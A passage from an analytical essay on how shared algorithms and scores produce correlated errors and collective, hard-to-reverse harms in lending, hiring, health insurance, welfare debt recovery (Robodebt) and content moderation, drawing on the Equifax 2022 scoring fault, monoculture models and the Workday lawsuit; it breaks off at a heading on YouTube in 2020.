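People share biases too, and working separately does not prevent them from making the same errors. The programs that Knight and Leveson's students wrote separately failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. For the AI agents in the 2026 repetition, the figure was about four times. The agents were not necessarily more independent than the students, because the groups differed in size and in how often single programs failed.

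*The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests a large difference in the other direction. It compares a correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But the human range comes from earlier work by Mannes and colleagues (2014), not from people answering the same 568 questions. If individuals had answered those questions, the shared outcomes would have raised their correlation too. The combined Metaculus forecast had a mean squared error of 0.084. If individual forecasts varied independently around it, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.68. The real gap between people and models may therefore be much smaller than the paper suggests.

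Some of the models' biases may have come from people. The Metaculus community's bias before ChatGPT's release varied across five subject areas much as the models' bias did, with a correlation of 0.87, though five areas are too few for this to be strong evidence.

Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared people and models more directly, on creative tasks. They found that language models' responses resemble one another much more than people's do, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. This is evidence that people vary more, but the study compared ideas rather than errors, and creative tasks are very different from credit decisions.

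For a single lender, it also matters how far one person's mistake can spread. Suppose 200 clerks each handle an equal share of the accounts, and each has a 1% chance of misreading a new rule in a given year. If they misread it independently, the share of accounts affected has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. If one model handles every account and has the same 1% chance of misreading the rule for all of them, the average is the same, but the standard deviation is about 10 points, roughly fourteen times as large. The clerks lose this advantage if the rule itself is wrong and they all follow it, though with 200 people applying it, someone is more likely to object.

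## When one score decides for many lenders and employers

A customer whom one lender misjudges can usually go to another, but this doesn't help if both rely on the same wrong score. In the spring of 2022, a fault at Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, sent wrong scores to many lenders at once.

### The Equifax error

On March 17, 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculates credit scores. Some scoring models use facts that depend on the date, such as a borrower's history of late payments. In an order against the company, the American consumer finance regulator CFPB (2025) found that the changed server calculated these from a fixed date instead of the current one. *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, the CFPB's summary of the order, attributes the fault to "test code" that Equifax had put into a live system. Equifax began to investigate on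 March 22, partly fixed the problem on April 6 and fully fixed it on April 8, according to its settlement with the Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024).

The CFPB cites Equifax's own analysis, which found that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were too low by 25 points or more. Equifax (2022) had earlier announced that most scores did not change and that fewer than 300,000 people saw a shift of 25 points or more. The figures are compatible because some of the shifts were upward, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported. The Inquirer also noted that the changes did not appear on credit reports, so a borrower who checked her report would not have found the error.

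Nobody has published a count of the people who lost a loan. Equifax said that only a small number may have received a different decision, while the CFPB found that thousands may have been offered worse terms. Losing 25 points makes no difference to someone far above a lender's cutoff, but someone just above it can be refused, and would probably be refused again by any other lender that uses the same score and a similar cutoff.

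Equifax also sold some of the incorrect data behind its scores, so scores that lenders and other companies calculated with their own models may have been wrong too. A lender that bought data only from another bureau would have avoided the error.

Equifax settled with Pennsylvania for $485,000 over about 51,000 residents whose scores fell. It settled with New York for $725,000 over about 76,000, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. Each settlement comes to roughly $9.50 per person, although New York's includes restitution for some of them, as Newsday reported. The CFPB's $15 million penalty also covers many unrelated violations, mostly in Equifax's handling of disputes over credit reports, so it does not measure the cost of the coding error. Equifax denied wrongdoing in the Pennsylvania settlement and did not admit any in the federal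 one, as the law firm Orrick (2025) notes.

The error was correlated across both cases and lenders. It came from ordinary software, not a trained model, but a lender that buys a score from outside would receive an AI error in the same way and would be just as unlikely to notice it in a single application.

### From one refusal to exclusion

Suppose a million creditworthy people each apply to five lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. The lenders make 500,000 wrong refusals in total, whether or not they share a score. If their errors are independent, about ten people get no offer at all, because the chance of all five lenders wrongly refusing the same person is one in 100,000. If all five use the same score and the same cutoff, 100,000 people get no offer and so suffer systemic exclusion.

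Each lender's error rate is 10% whether or not its errors coincide with other lenders' errors, so no lender could see the difference in its own records. The harm depends on how the refusals are distributed among borrowers. A borrower who is refused once loses an afternoon, but one who is refused five times may have to go without the car she needs to get to work.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share that independent failures would produce:

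homogenization = observed rate of failure by all systems / product of the systems' separate failure rates

A value of 1 means that the systems fail the same person no more often than would happen by chance. For the five lenders with a shared score, the value is 0.1 divided by 0.00001, or 10,000. The value can be high even when few people are excluded. If two lenders each misjudge only one applicant in 1,000, and it is always the same applicant, the value is 1,000.

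Companies rarely use identical systems, so Bommasani and colleagues asked whether sharing only some parts has a similar effect. On three algorithmic fairness datasets, systems trained on the same data failed the same people more often. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check that compares only groups could miss much of it.

Building several systems on one foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, did not always make them fail the same people. Outcomes were more alike when the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of the unchanged model than when they retrained the model itself. These models are several years old, but the finding suggests that knowing which model two firms share isn't enough to predict how often they will reject the same person.

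Employers rejected the same people long before they had algorithms, because they wanted similar qualifications and had similar prejudices, though some were more prejudiced than others. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study by Kline and others in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview. Applicants could therefore hope to find a fairer firm, but they have less reason to hope if the biased and fairer firms buy the same screening tool.

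*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulates a hiring market using real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm has a language model rank the applicants for the same job and interviews the top quarter. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. If all the firms had used one model, 75% would have got none, because every firm would have interviewed the same quarter.

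Five or six firms that choose at random would also leave about 20% of applicants without an interview. By this measure, 20 firms with different language models gave applicants the equivalent of about five or six independent chances. The comparison with random choice is harsh, though, because competent recruiters would also agree that some people don't suit the job, so not everyone in the 20% was wrongly rejected.

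An interview also doesn't guarantee a job. Firms that all interview the same people can't all hire them, so those that lose out have to consider lower-ranked applicants.

### Better for each firm, worse for both

Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled two firms competing for the same candidates. The firms hire one person each, in random order, and the second firm chooses from whoever is left. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

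Here is an example with three candidates. Dana is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. Any evaluation either recognises Dana and ranks her first, or misses her and ranks her last. Each firm's recruiter misses her 40% of the time, independently of the other firm's recruiter, while the algorithm misses her only 20% of the time. The chances of hiring her are then:

| What the firms use | Firm 1 hires Dana | Firm 2 hires Dana | Either firm hires Dana |
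|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 42% | 42% | 84% |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, firm 2 its recruiter | 56% | 36% | 92% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 40% | 80% |

If firm 2 uses a recruiter, firm 1 can raise its chance of hiring Dana from 42% to 56% by switching to the algorithm. If firm 2 already uses the algorithm, switching raises firm 1's chance from 36% to 40%. The same is true for firm 2, so both adopt the algorithm, and each ends up with a 40% chance instead of the 42% it had when both used recruiters. The algorithm makes half as many mistakes as a recruiter, but when it misses Dana, both firms miss her. This happens 20% of the time, whereas two recruiters both miss her 16% of the time.

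Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen however good the recruiters are. For any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm gains by adopting, whatever its rival does, but that lowers the average quality of the people the two firms hire when both use it. The proof requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings of equal accuracy disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the second on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Both conditions hold in Dana's case.

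Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared system can do worse even in normal conditions, when nothing malfunctions. The usual warning about monoculture is that a shared system works well until some shock makes it fail everywhere. But their theorem does not apply to every better algorithm. If the one in the example missed Dana less than 16% of the time, the two firms together would be better off sharing it.

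The loss is also limited. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) generalised the model and proved that firms acting in their own interest always achieve at least half of the best possible value. They describe this as close to optimal, though a market could still lose up to half of the possible value. The bound also concerns the total quality of hires, so we can infer little from it about what happens to someone like Dana.

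### When the number of jobs is fixed

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, questioned whether a shared algorithm excludes more people. In their model, many firms compete for many applicants, and each firm sees only an estimate of an applicant's value, with random error. Firms that share an algorithm all see the same estimate, while firms that don't each make their own. There are fewer jobs than applicants, and the firms fill every job, so the same number of people go without work in both cases.

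This result differs from the example of the five lenders because the firms adjust their cutoffs. Independent estimates give each applicant many chances to score above a cutoff. With unchanged cutoffs, the firms would make offers to more people than they have jobs for, so they raise the cutoffs until the number of people with offers matches the number of jobs.

Sharing one algorithm changes which applicants go without a job. When many firms judge independently, an applicant gets a job if the highest of their estimates of her is above the hiring cutoff. Provided that very large errors are rare, nearly all the jobs then go to the strongest applicants. When firms share one estimate, a strong applicant who gets an unlucky score is rejected everywhere, and a weaker applicant takes the job. However, everyone hired under the shared algorithm gets her first choice, because a score high enough for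 one firm is high enough for all of them. Applicants as a group therefore do better by this measure, while firms do worse.

According to Hedden and Raghavan, later work by Peng and Garg found that if very large errors are common, independent judgments by many firms do no better than a lottery. Peng and Garg also say their results do not address the worry that a shared algorithm could spread racial or social bias across a whole market.

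Hedden and Raghavan address that worry. Suppose 100 candidates apply to 90 firms with one job each. If the firms share a ranking, a group of ten gets no jobs only if the ranking puts all ten at the bottom. Separate algorithms can exclude the group even when none of them ranks it last, so they need not all be biased against it. If each firm has a different favourite and hires that person, even a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second can end up without a job.

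Whether sharing one algorithm or using a mixture is riskier for a group depends on the algorithms. If they amount to random rankings, the risk is equal. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group gets nothing, while a mixture might prevent that. If no algorithm is that biased, only sharing one guarantees that no group is shut out completely. Hedden and Raghavan do not think any of these models is obviously the most realistic. This is a modest defence of monoculture, since it shows only that sharing one algorithm could be better or worse for groups.

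Their more practical point is that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect. With several algorithms, the result depends on the rankings, the order in which firms hire, and how their choices interact. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each hires its first choice, so B gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, the same two candidates are hired. Neither ranking alone explains why B gets no job. But a single algorithm is easier to examine only if someone has access to it and a reason to look, and no borrower could have found the Equifax fault in her own credit report.

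Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that real alternatives to monoculture are as independent as they are in the models, since recruiters share biases and algorithms share training data. They suggest that a shared algorithm could combine many separate judgments. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms picked better people when they used a ranking based on the average of all their estimates than when each firm relied on its own. They admit that collecting the judgments may cost too much to be practical.

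Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about learning most compelling. An algorithm that wrongly rejects an option stops gathering evidence about it, so the mistake may never be discovered. With separate algorithms, one may still try the option. Hedden and Raghavan proved that when there are two options with unknown payoffs, separate learners will more often identify the better one in the long run. They note that deliberate experiments, which large online platforms already run, can supply the missing evidence.

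### Whether the argument carries over to credit

Hedden and Raghavan believe that lending resembles hiring. They write that, to a first approximation, creditors have a certain amount of money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. They therefore do not expect a shared algorithm to exclude more people from credit.

They also concede that if every firm accepts anyone above a fixed score, independent algorithms will accept more people. For jobs, they dismiss this case because it would require extra jobs. Credit is different because a lender that finds another 1,000 good customers can often raise the money to lend to them. If it sets its cutoff at the score below which it expects loans to be unprofitable, the number of loans it makes depends on how many applicants clear the cutoff. In that case, the five lenders make loans to about 100,000 additional creditworthy people when their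 errors are independent.

The Equifax error shows why cutoffs may not adjust in time. A lender with a fixed number of loans to make would have had to lower its cutoff when scores fell, but no lender could do this deliberately before it knew about the fault. Until then, an applicant whose score fell below the cutoff was denied a loan, and no one else got one as a result. Applicants whose scores rose might have received loans they would otherwise have been denied, but that did not help the people whose scores fell.

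Credit cards also differ from jobs in that one person can hold several. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a single ranking would exclude more people from film awards, since one actor can win them all. Similarly, even if the total number of cards were fixed, five lenders using the same score could each give a card to the same people, leaving everyone else with none. Mortgages are closer to jobs, because a borrower normally takes only one on a given house.

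A good argument for the shared score is that independent scores let more bad borrowers through. Suppose that 200,000 people who will not repay also apply to the five lenders, and that each lender wrongly accepts 10% of them. With a shared score, 20,000 of them get credit. With independent scores, about 82,000 find at least one lender that accepts them. The lenders lose money on these customers and have to tighten their cutoffs, so they also refuse more good borrowers. The benefit of independence is therefore smaller than the example of 100,000 excluded people suggests. But lenders do not have to tighten until they make exactly as many loans as before, whereas employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill.

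The claim that monoculture leaves the number of excluded people unchanged therefore holds in a market with a fixed number of places, where each person can fill only one at a time. It is weaker for mortgages, and weaker still for credit cards. The argument about learning is also stronger in credit, because if every lender refuses the same applicant, nobody learns how she would have repaid.

### Why exclusion might be wrong

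Much of the philosophical debate goes back to *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. They argue that one employer's arbitrary decision is usually not a serious moral wrong, since the applicant can try elsewhere, but that an arbitrary rule shared by many employers is worse because it can shut a person out of many opportunities. Hedden and Raghavan interpret Creel and Hellman as saying that this is a problem even when the people affected do not belong to a recognised social group. Laws against discrimination by race or age might not protect those people.

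In later work, Creel bases the objection on contractualism, a moral theory under which a proposed system of rules is unacceptable if anyone could reasonably reject it. Creel argues that people whom a shared algorithm excludes everywhere could reasonably reject it if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce exclusion rather than just move it to other people. Creel's preferred alternative is for firms to add some randomness to their screening.

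Hedden and Raghavan reply that Creel gives too much weight to reaching a human reviewer. An applicant gains little if her résumé passes the first screen but she never gets an interview and never learns that it passed. They also question whether fairness requires giving everyone a chance. Suppose one candidate deserves a 90% chance of a job and another deserves 10%. Giving the first candidate the job outright is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

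Creel's condition that an alternative must do more than move the exclusion to other people is hard to satisfy in hiring. If the number of jobs is fixed, any alternative that gives one person a job takes it from someone else, so the argument against a shared score has to rest on who deserves the job or on the value of having a chance. In card lending, an alternative could leave fewer creditworthy people without any credit, which would give the people excluded by a shared score a stronger complaint. Its strength would depend on how much the alternative costs in bad loans, some of which also harm the borrowers.

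### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are now considering a version of the complaint. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for managing staff and recruitment. He alleges that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He also alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

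No court has decided whether these allegations are true. The rulings so far concern who may sue and under which laws. On May 16, 2025, the court preliminarily approved a collective action over age discrimination, so that other applicants could hear about the case and join it. More than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026, a judge allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

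In two filings on November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday argues that it "made none of the decisions" at issue and that there is no evidence its AI scored the members of the collective. The court will hear the motion to break up the collective on March 9, 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). If Workday wins that motion, the members would have to bring their age claims individually.

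An applicant could be rejected a hundred times without one algorithm being the cause. If every application had an independent 3% chance of success, about one applicant in 20 would be rejected 100 times in a row. Showing a common cause would require evidence that the same tool scored the applications and that employers acted on the scores.

More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, but the company disputes that there was a single tool. It says that two different companies built the three features in the case and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides which features to switch on and how to configure them. If so, the applicants may have faced many different systems under one brand name. If the plaintiffs are right, one vendor's software had much the same effect at hundreds of employers, and no employer could have discovered this from its own records alone.

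## Why decisions that can each be undone may not be undone together

A lender can correct one wrong credit limit in minutes. If a fault affects several hundred thousand limits, each is still as easy to correct, but the lender may be unable to correct them all, or may finish only after the damage has spread beyond the accounts. Collective irreversibility is this inability to undo a whole set of decisions, or its effects, even though any one of the decisions could be undone.

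### Errors that build up unnoticed

Suppose the imaginary lender's model starts misreading the income documents of self-employed customers and sets limits too low for another 100,000 of them each month. Low limits cause no bad debts, so the lender's losses look normal. If the lender takes five months to notice, 500,000 customers have the wrong limit, compared with about 23,000 if it takes a week. The damage depends on how long the lender takes to notice as well as on how often the model goes wrong, which is why Christiano's definition of low stakes includes everything a system can do before retraining corrects it.

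Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from a decision into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure and level of automation) × average severity of the harm

They argue that organisations spend too much on reducing the first factor, by improving their models, and too little on reducing the second. Under their assumptions, the second factor equals the chance that a faulty output takes effect before anyone stops it. Because a good override is little use if nobody notices the fault, they rate a system's automation by the worst of three things: how much authority it has, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people detect its faults.

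The framework is theoretical and leaves out two things that matter for low-stakes decisions. It gives an average loss per decision, so 500,000 scattered mistakes look the same as 500,000 in one batch. It also treats harm as certain once an output takes effect, but people consider credit limits safe to delegate because someone can correct them afterwards.

### Few people challenge a decision

An organisation might rely on the people affected to tell it about errors. American health insurance provides unusually good data on how often they do. Private plans called Medicare Advantage cover about 33 million people, most of them over 65, under the public Medicare programme. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay.

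*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, covers the latest year with full figures on appeals. Insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those. Insurers therefore reversed about 380,000 denials, or 9% of the total, and about 3.6 million were never appealed.

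The share of unchallenged denials that were wrong may be below 80%, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. KFF also points out that some requests may have lacked the right documents the first time. But if insurers would have reversed even one in ten of the unchallenged denials, that would be another 360,000 reversals, nearly as many as they actually made.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (August 2026) gives newer but narrower figures. In 2025, the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so there is no appeal rate for 2025. The 67% isn't directly comparable with the earlier reversal rate because it leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests.

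None of these figures separates decisions by AI from decisions by people, so they show how well appeals work but can't be used to estimate AI's error rate. If a shared fault wrongly denied 100,000 requests and patients responded as they did in 2024, appeals would correct about 9,300 denials. The rest would stand unless someone noticed that the overturned denials had a common cause.

Appeals probably work even less well for the low-stakes decisions that seem safe to delegate, because people have less reason to report mistakes. A patient who has been denied a hospital stay has a good reason to appeal, but a customer whose credit limit is $300 too low may sensibly decide that an appeal isn't worth an afternoon. People who benefit from an error, such as customers whose limits are too high, have no reason to complain.

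### The correction queue

Once the lender knows about its 500,000 wrong limits, it has to check each customer's documents by hand. Its 100 reviewers each handle 40 cases a day, or 4,000 in total, so the work takes 125 working days, or about six months. The average customer waits about 62 working days. If a low limit costs each customer $2 a day in more expensive credit elsewhere, the wait alone costs customers about $62 million in total.

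For n errors and a capacity of c corrections a day, the total waiting time is about:

total waiting time = n² / (2c)

If there are twice as many errors, twice as many people wait in the queue and each waits twice as long on average, so the total wait is four times as long. A queue is therefore one realistic way for harm to grow with the square of the number of errors.

The queue exists only because the errors were discovered together. If the lender made the same 500,000 errors at a steady rate over a year of 250 working days, and discovered each one immediately, its reviewers would receive 2,000 cases a day. They could handle twice that, so hardly anyone would wait. Even a lender with enough reviewers for double its average number of errors can have far too few after a shared fault.

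Clearing the backlog takes longer if the faulty system keeps running. If it adds 3,000 errors a day, the same reviewers need 500 working days, and if it adds 4,000, they never finish. Switching the system off stops the new errors, but the reviewers may then have to make all the routine decisions it used to make.

Some shared faults create no queue. If the model has treated monthly pay as weekly pay, the lender can rerun every affected account overnight with the right figure. It could not do that with 500,000 unrelated mistakes. A queue forms when correcting a decision takes facts the organisation doesn't have or judgment about the individual case, or when someone else made the decision. Equifax fixed its scores about three weeks after the fault began, but it could not change the offers lenders had made in the meantime.

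### Damage that correction does not reach

A borrower who accepted a worse mortgage because of a wrong score may keep paying for it long after the bureau has corrected the score. If a lender refuses someone a car loan and she loses her job because she can't get to work, approving the loan six months later won't bring the job back. Medical treatment that arrives late may do less good. In each case the organisation can reverse its own decision and still leave most of the harm in place, and the longer it takes to detect the error and work through the queue, the more the harm can spread.

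Some effects appear only when the number of errors passes a threshold. Once losses have used up a lender's capital, for example, it may close, and later repayments will not reopen it. Trading firms can run out of capital within an hour. Correcting many errors at once can also push people over a threshold. If a lender that has given 500,000 customers too much credit cuts all their limits in the same month, some who could have managed a gradual cut may default.

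Undoing the decisions may also require people who have left. The 125-day estimate assumed 100 trained reviewers. If the lender has kept only 20 because the system worked well for years, the same backlog takes 625 working days, or two and a half years. It can hire more, but they need training, and the people who could train them may have left too. Much of the saving from automation comes from employing fewer people, so the business case for delegating decisions often depends on cutting the staff needed to reverse them.

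### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The system applied arithmetic chosen by officials and did not use machine learning, so it provides no evidence about how often AI models err. But it does show what can happen when a single fault affects hundreds of thousands of decisions that could each be corrected individually.

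The fault was income averaging. A person's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The system divided the total evenly between the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and lived on benefits for the second half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Averaging would show her earning A$1,000 every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden income the whole time she was claiming. The method worked for people with steady pay, but many welfare recipients don't have it. An expert who reported to the later public inquiry wrote in Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to be misjudged, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

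The department had compared tax and benefit records for years, but its staff had investigated only the most suspicious cases, about 20,000 a year. The new plan covered 866,857 discrepancies, which would have taken staff 43 years to investigate at that rate. By late 2016 the system was sending 20,000 letters a week. These figures come from the inquiry, a Royal Commission. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces its overview at length.

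The letters asked people to explain the discrepancy, and if they didn't, the system averaged their income and raised a debt. In 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact. Some had moved since they last claimed. Others logged on and confirmed their correct annual income without any warning that the system would average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

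In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) noted that everyone had the right to challenge a debt and that the debt letters mentioned this right. But the right was hard to use. The notices did not explain how the system had calculated the debt, and the department deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the first letters. People needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

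Some people appealed and won, and by the end of May 2017 a tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 cases. The department recalculated those debts from other evidence but kept averaging everyone else's income, so each appeal corrected only one debt. The department could have appealed the rulings to settle the point of law but did not. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended a system for bringing cases with wider legal or policy implications to senior officials' attention.

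The delay was long mainly because the government kept the scheme going after its problems were known. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Wrong debts were widely reported by January 2017, and the Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Instead, ministers and officials defended it until November 19, 2019, shortly before they settled a test case they expected to lose. In the end, about 433,000 people had unlawful debts, so as many as three quarters of them may have received theirs after the problem was public.

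A lender that discovers an accidental fault would normally act much faster, as Equifax did. But the Australian government expected the scheme to save money, and an organisation that gains from a shared error has less reason to look for it or to believe the people who report it. Insurers that wrongly deny treatment have a similar incentive.

### What Australia could and could not repay

Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, of which the government had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 people. SBS reported higher counts of 470,000 debts, in *Federal government to repay 470,000 wrongly issued robodebts worth $720 million*, and later 526,000 recipients.

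The government returned the money surprisingly quickly. Refunds began in late July 2020, and by the time the parties settled a class action that November, it had paid back A$707.9 million, according to Murphy. Because the debts shared a cause, the government could cancel every one that rested on averaging without trying to work out who had really been overpaid. This was fast, but it meant giving up some debts that might have been valid. In 2022 a new government also dropped the reviews that were still open, because pursuing them would be expensive and slow, SBS reported.

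Compensation for the harm the debts caused has taken far longer. The first settlement, of A$112 million, came in 2021. In June 2026, after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the court approved a second, with A$475 million for the people affected and up to A$60 million for distributing it. People can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. The fixed payments run from October 2026 to March 2027. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, individual payments should start only in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

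Even with money on offer, only about 125,000 of the roughly 450,000 people affected registered, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. The same report puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. That is about the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so most of it is money the government had no legal basis to claim. The budget package that introduced the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

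An official could set any single debt to zero in the database, and in 2020 officials did so for all of them, but no refund could repair some of the harm the demands had already done. Beach refers to many documented cases in which people's deaths were connected to a Robodebt, and writes of suffering "for which no monetary compensation could ever be adequate". The new settlement lets people who were close to those who died claim if they suffered psychiatric illness as a result.

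### Older ideas about small decisions

The economist Alfred Kahn described a related problem in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Travellers drove or flew when it suited them, and valued the train mainly because it still ran in bad weather. Each choice was reasonable, but together they left the railway with too little fare revenue to survive. Nobody had asked the travellers whether they would pay to keep the train available, and they might have said yes. Kahn saw this as a market failure, since people had made a large decision through many small purchases without considering it as a whole.

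Kahn explains how a series of choices that each look sensible can lead to a result that the people making them would have rejected. This describes the lender's customers better than it describes the lender's model. Each customer may be right not to spend an afternoon appealing over $300, but if they all reason this way, a fault that affects all of them can go unreported. The model fits poorly because the lender adopts it in one decision and could consider the total effect first, whereas Kahn's travellers chose independently and none of them could have saved the railway alone. The travellers were not making mistakes, either.

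In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982), the ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to nature. Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshes between 1950 and 1970. Nobody had planned this, but landowners had converted hundreds of small tracts one by one. Odum wanted planners and scientists to consider whole landscapes because the loss of any one tract could seem minor.

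Odum's account is useful for effects that depend on a running total, and a public body that approves each marsh conversion separately is much like an organisation that grades AI decisions separately. But marshes disappear over decades, through choices with many different causes, and even a single drained tract may be hard to restore. A faulty model can produce its errors in a day, and each is easy to reverse at first. Those errors also share a single cause, so one repair can stop new ones, while no single repair would have saved the marshes.

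In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined when to put off a step that cannot be reversed, such as developing a wild area. They showed that if better information will arrive later, keeping the option open has a value of its own, even for someone who does not mind risk. Economists call this value "quasi-option value".

For example, dismissing the lender's reviewers now would save $4 million over the rest of this year and $10 million next year. But there is a 30% chance that the model will turn out to have a serious fault, in which case having no reviewers would cost $30 million next year. The expected saving next year is therefore $10 million minus $9 million, or $1 million. Dismissing them looks worthwhile in both years, with a total expected gain of $5 million.

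Suppose the lender will know by the end of this year whether the model is faulty. If it waits, it gives up this year's $4 million saving, but next year it can choose to dismiss the reviewers only if the model is sound. That option is worth 70% of $10 million, or $7 million, so waiting is better by $2 million. Dismissing the reviewers now makes sense only if it would save more than $6 million this year.

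Arrow and Fisher's argument is about one decision-maker facing a step known to be irreversible. A lender that examined its credit limits one at a time would find no such step, because it can change any of them next month. The argument applies to the larger choices around them, such as dismissing the reviewers or discarding the old procedures. It also depends on learning something while waiting. If the fault appears only once in a hundred years, the lender will learn almost nothing from another year without it, and the reason to keep the reviewers has to be what they could do if the fault occurred.

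## Content moderation: one classifier applied to billions of posts

Removing a post is a low-stakes decision, like setting a credit limit, because a social media company can quickly restore a post it removed by mistake. On some large platforms, software now makes nearly all of these decisions on its own. Platforms publish counts of their removals, appeals and reversals, so outsiders can see some of the effects of one system's repeated errors.

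### From score to reinstatement

A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories. It gives each post a score, such as the estimated probability that the post is hate speech, and the platform acts on posts that score above a threshold, either by removing them immediately or by asking a person to review them first. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a common division of labour, in which software decides the easy cases and helps people with the hard ones. This works only if the model's wrong classifications have low confidence. If it misclassifies a whole type of post with high confidence, no reviewer will see those posts.

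The European Union's Digital Services Act then requires the platform to tell the user which rule it applied and why. The explanation has to be as precise as reasonably possible, but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) notes that the Act sets no benchmark for precision and that most explanations merely cite a breach of the platform's terms. A user who gets such a notice can hardly tell whether thousands of others lost posts for the same mistaken reason. She can complain to the platform and, if that fails, go to an independent dispute body. If she wins, the platform usually restores the post.

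Small changes to the threshold have large effects. Suppose a platform receives a billion posts a day, of which 10 million break its rules. The scores of good and bad posts follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres three standard deviations apart. With the threshold at the centre of the bad posts' curve, the platform removes 5 million bad posts and 1.34 million good ones. If it lowers the threshold by 0.2 standard deviations, it removes another 790,000 bad posts and another 1.19 million good ones.

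Whether that is an improvement depends on what each kind of mistake costs. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models used as moderators, compares them with this formula:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

π is the share of posts that are harmful, FA is the share of harmless posts the model flags, Miss is the share of harmful posts it doesn't flag, and λ is how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. In the example, the lower threshold is better only if a miss is more than about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A new model changes both FA and Miss, so replacing the model can alter as many outcomes as moving the threshold.

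Hate speech is harder to separate from other posts than the example assumes. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested models on tweets in several languages and found many false positives even among the tweets with the highest scores, and lowering the cutoff added many more. The study concluded that full automation would either remove a lot of harmless content or miss much of the hate speech. The strongest model it tested, GPT-5.1, is now well behind the best, so current systems may do better.

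### YouTube in 2020

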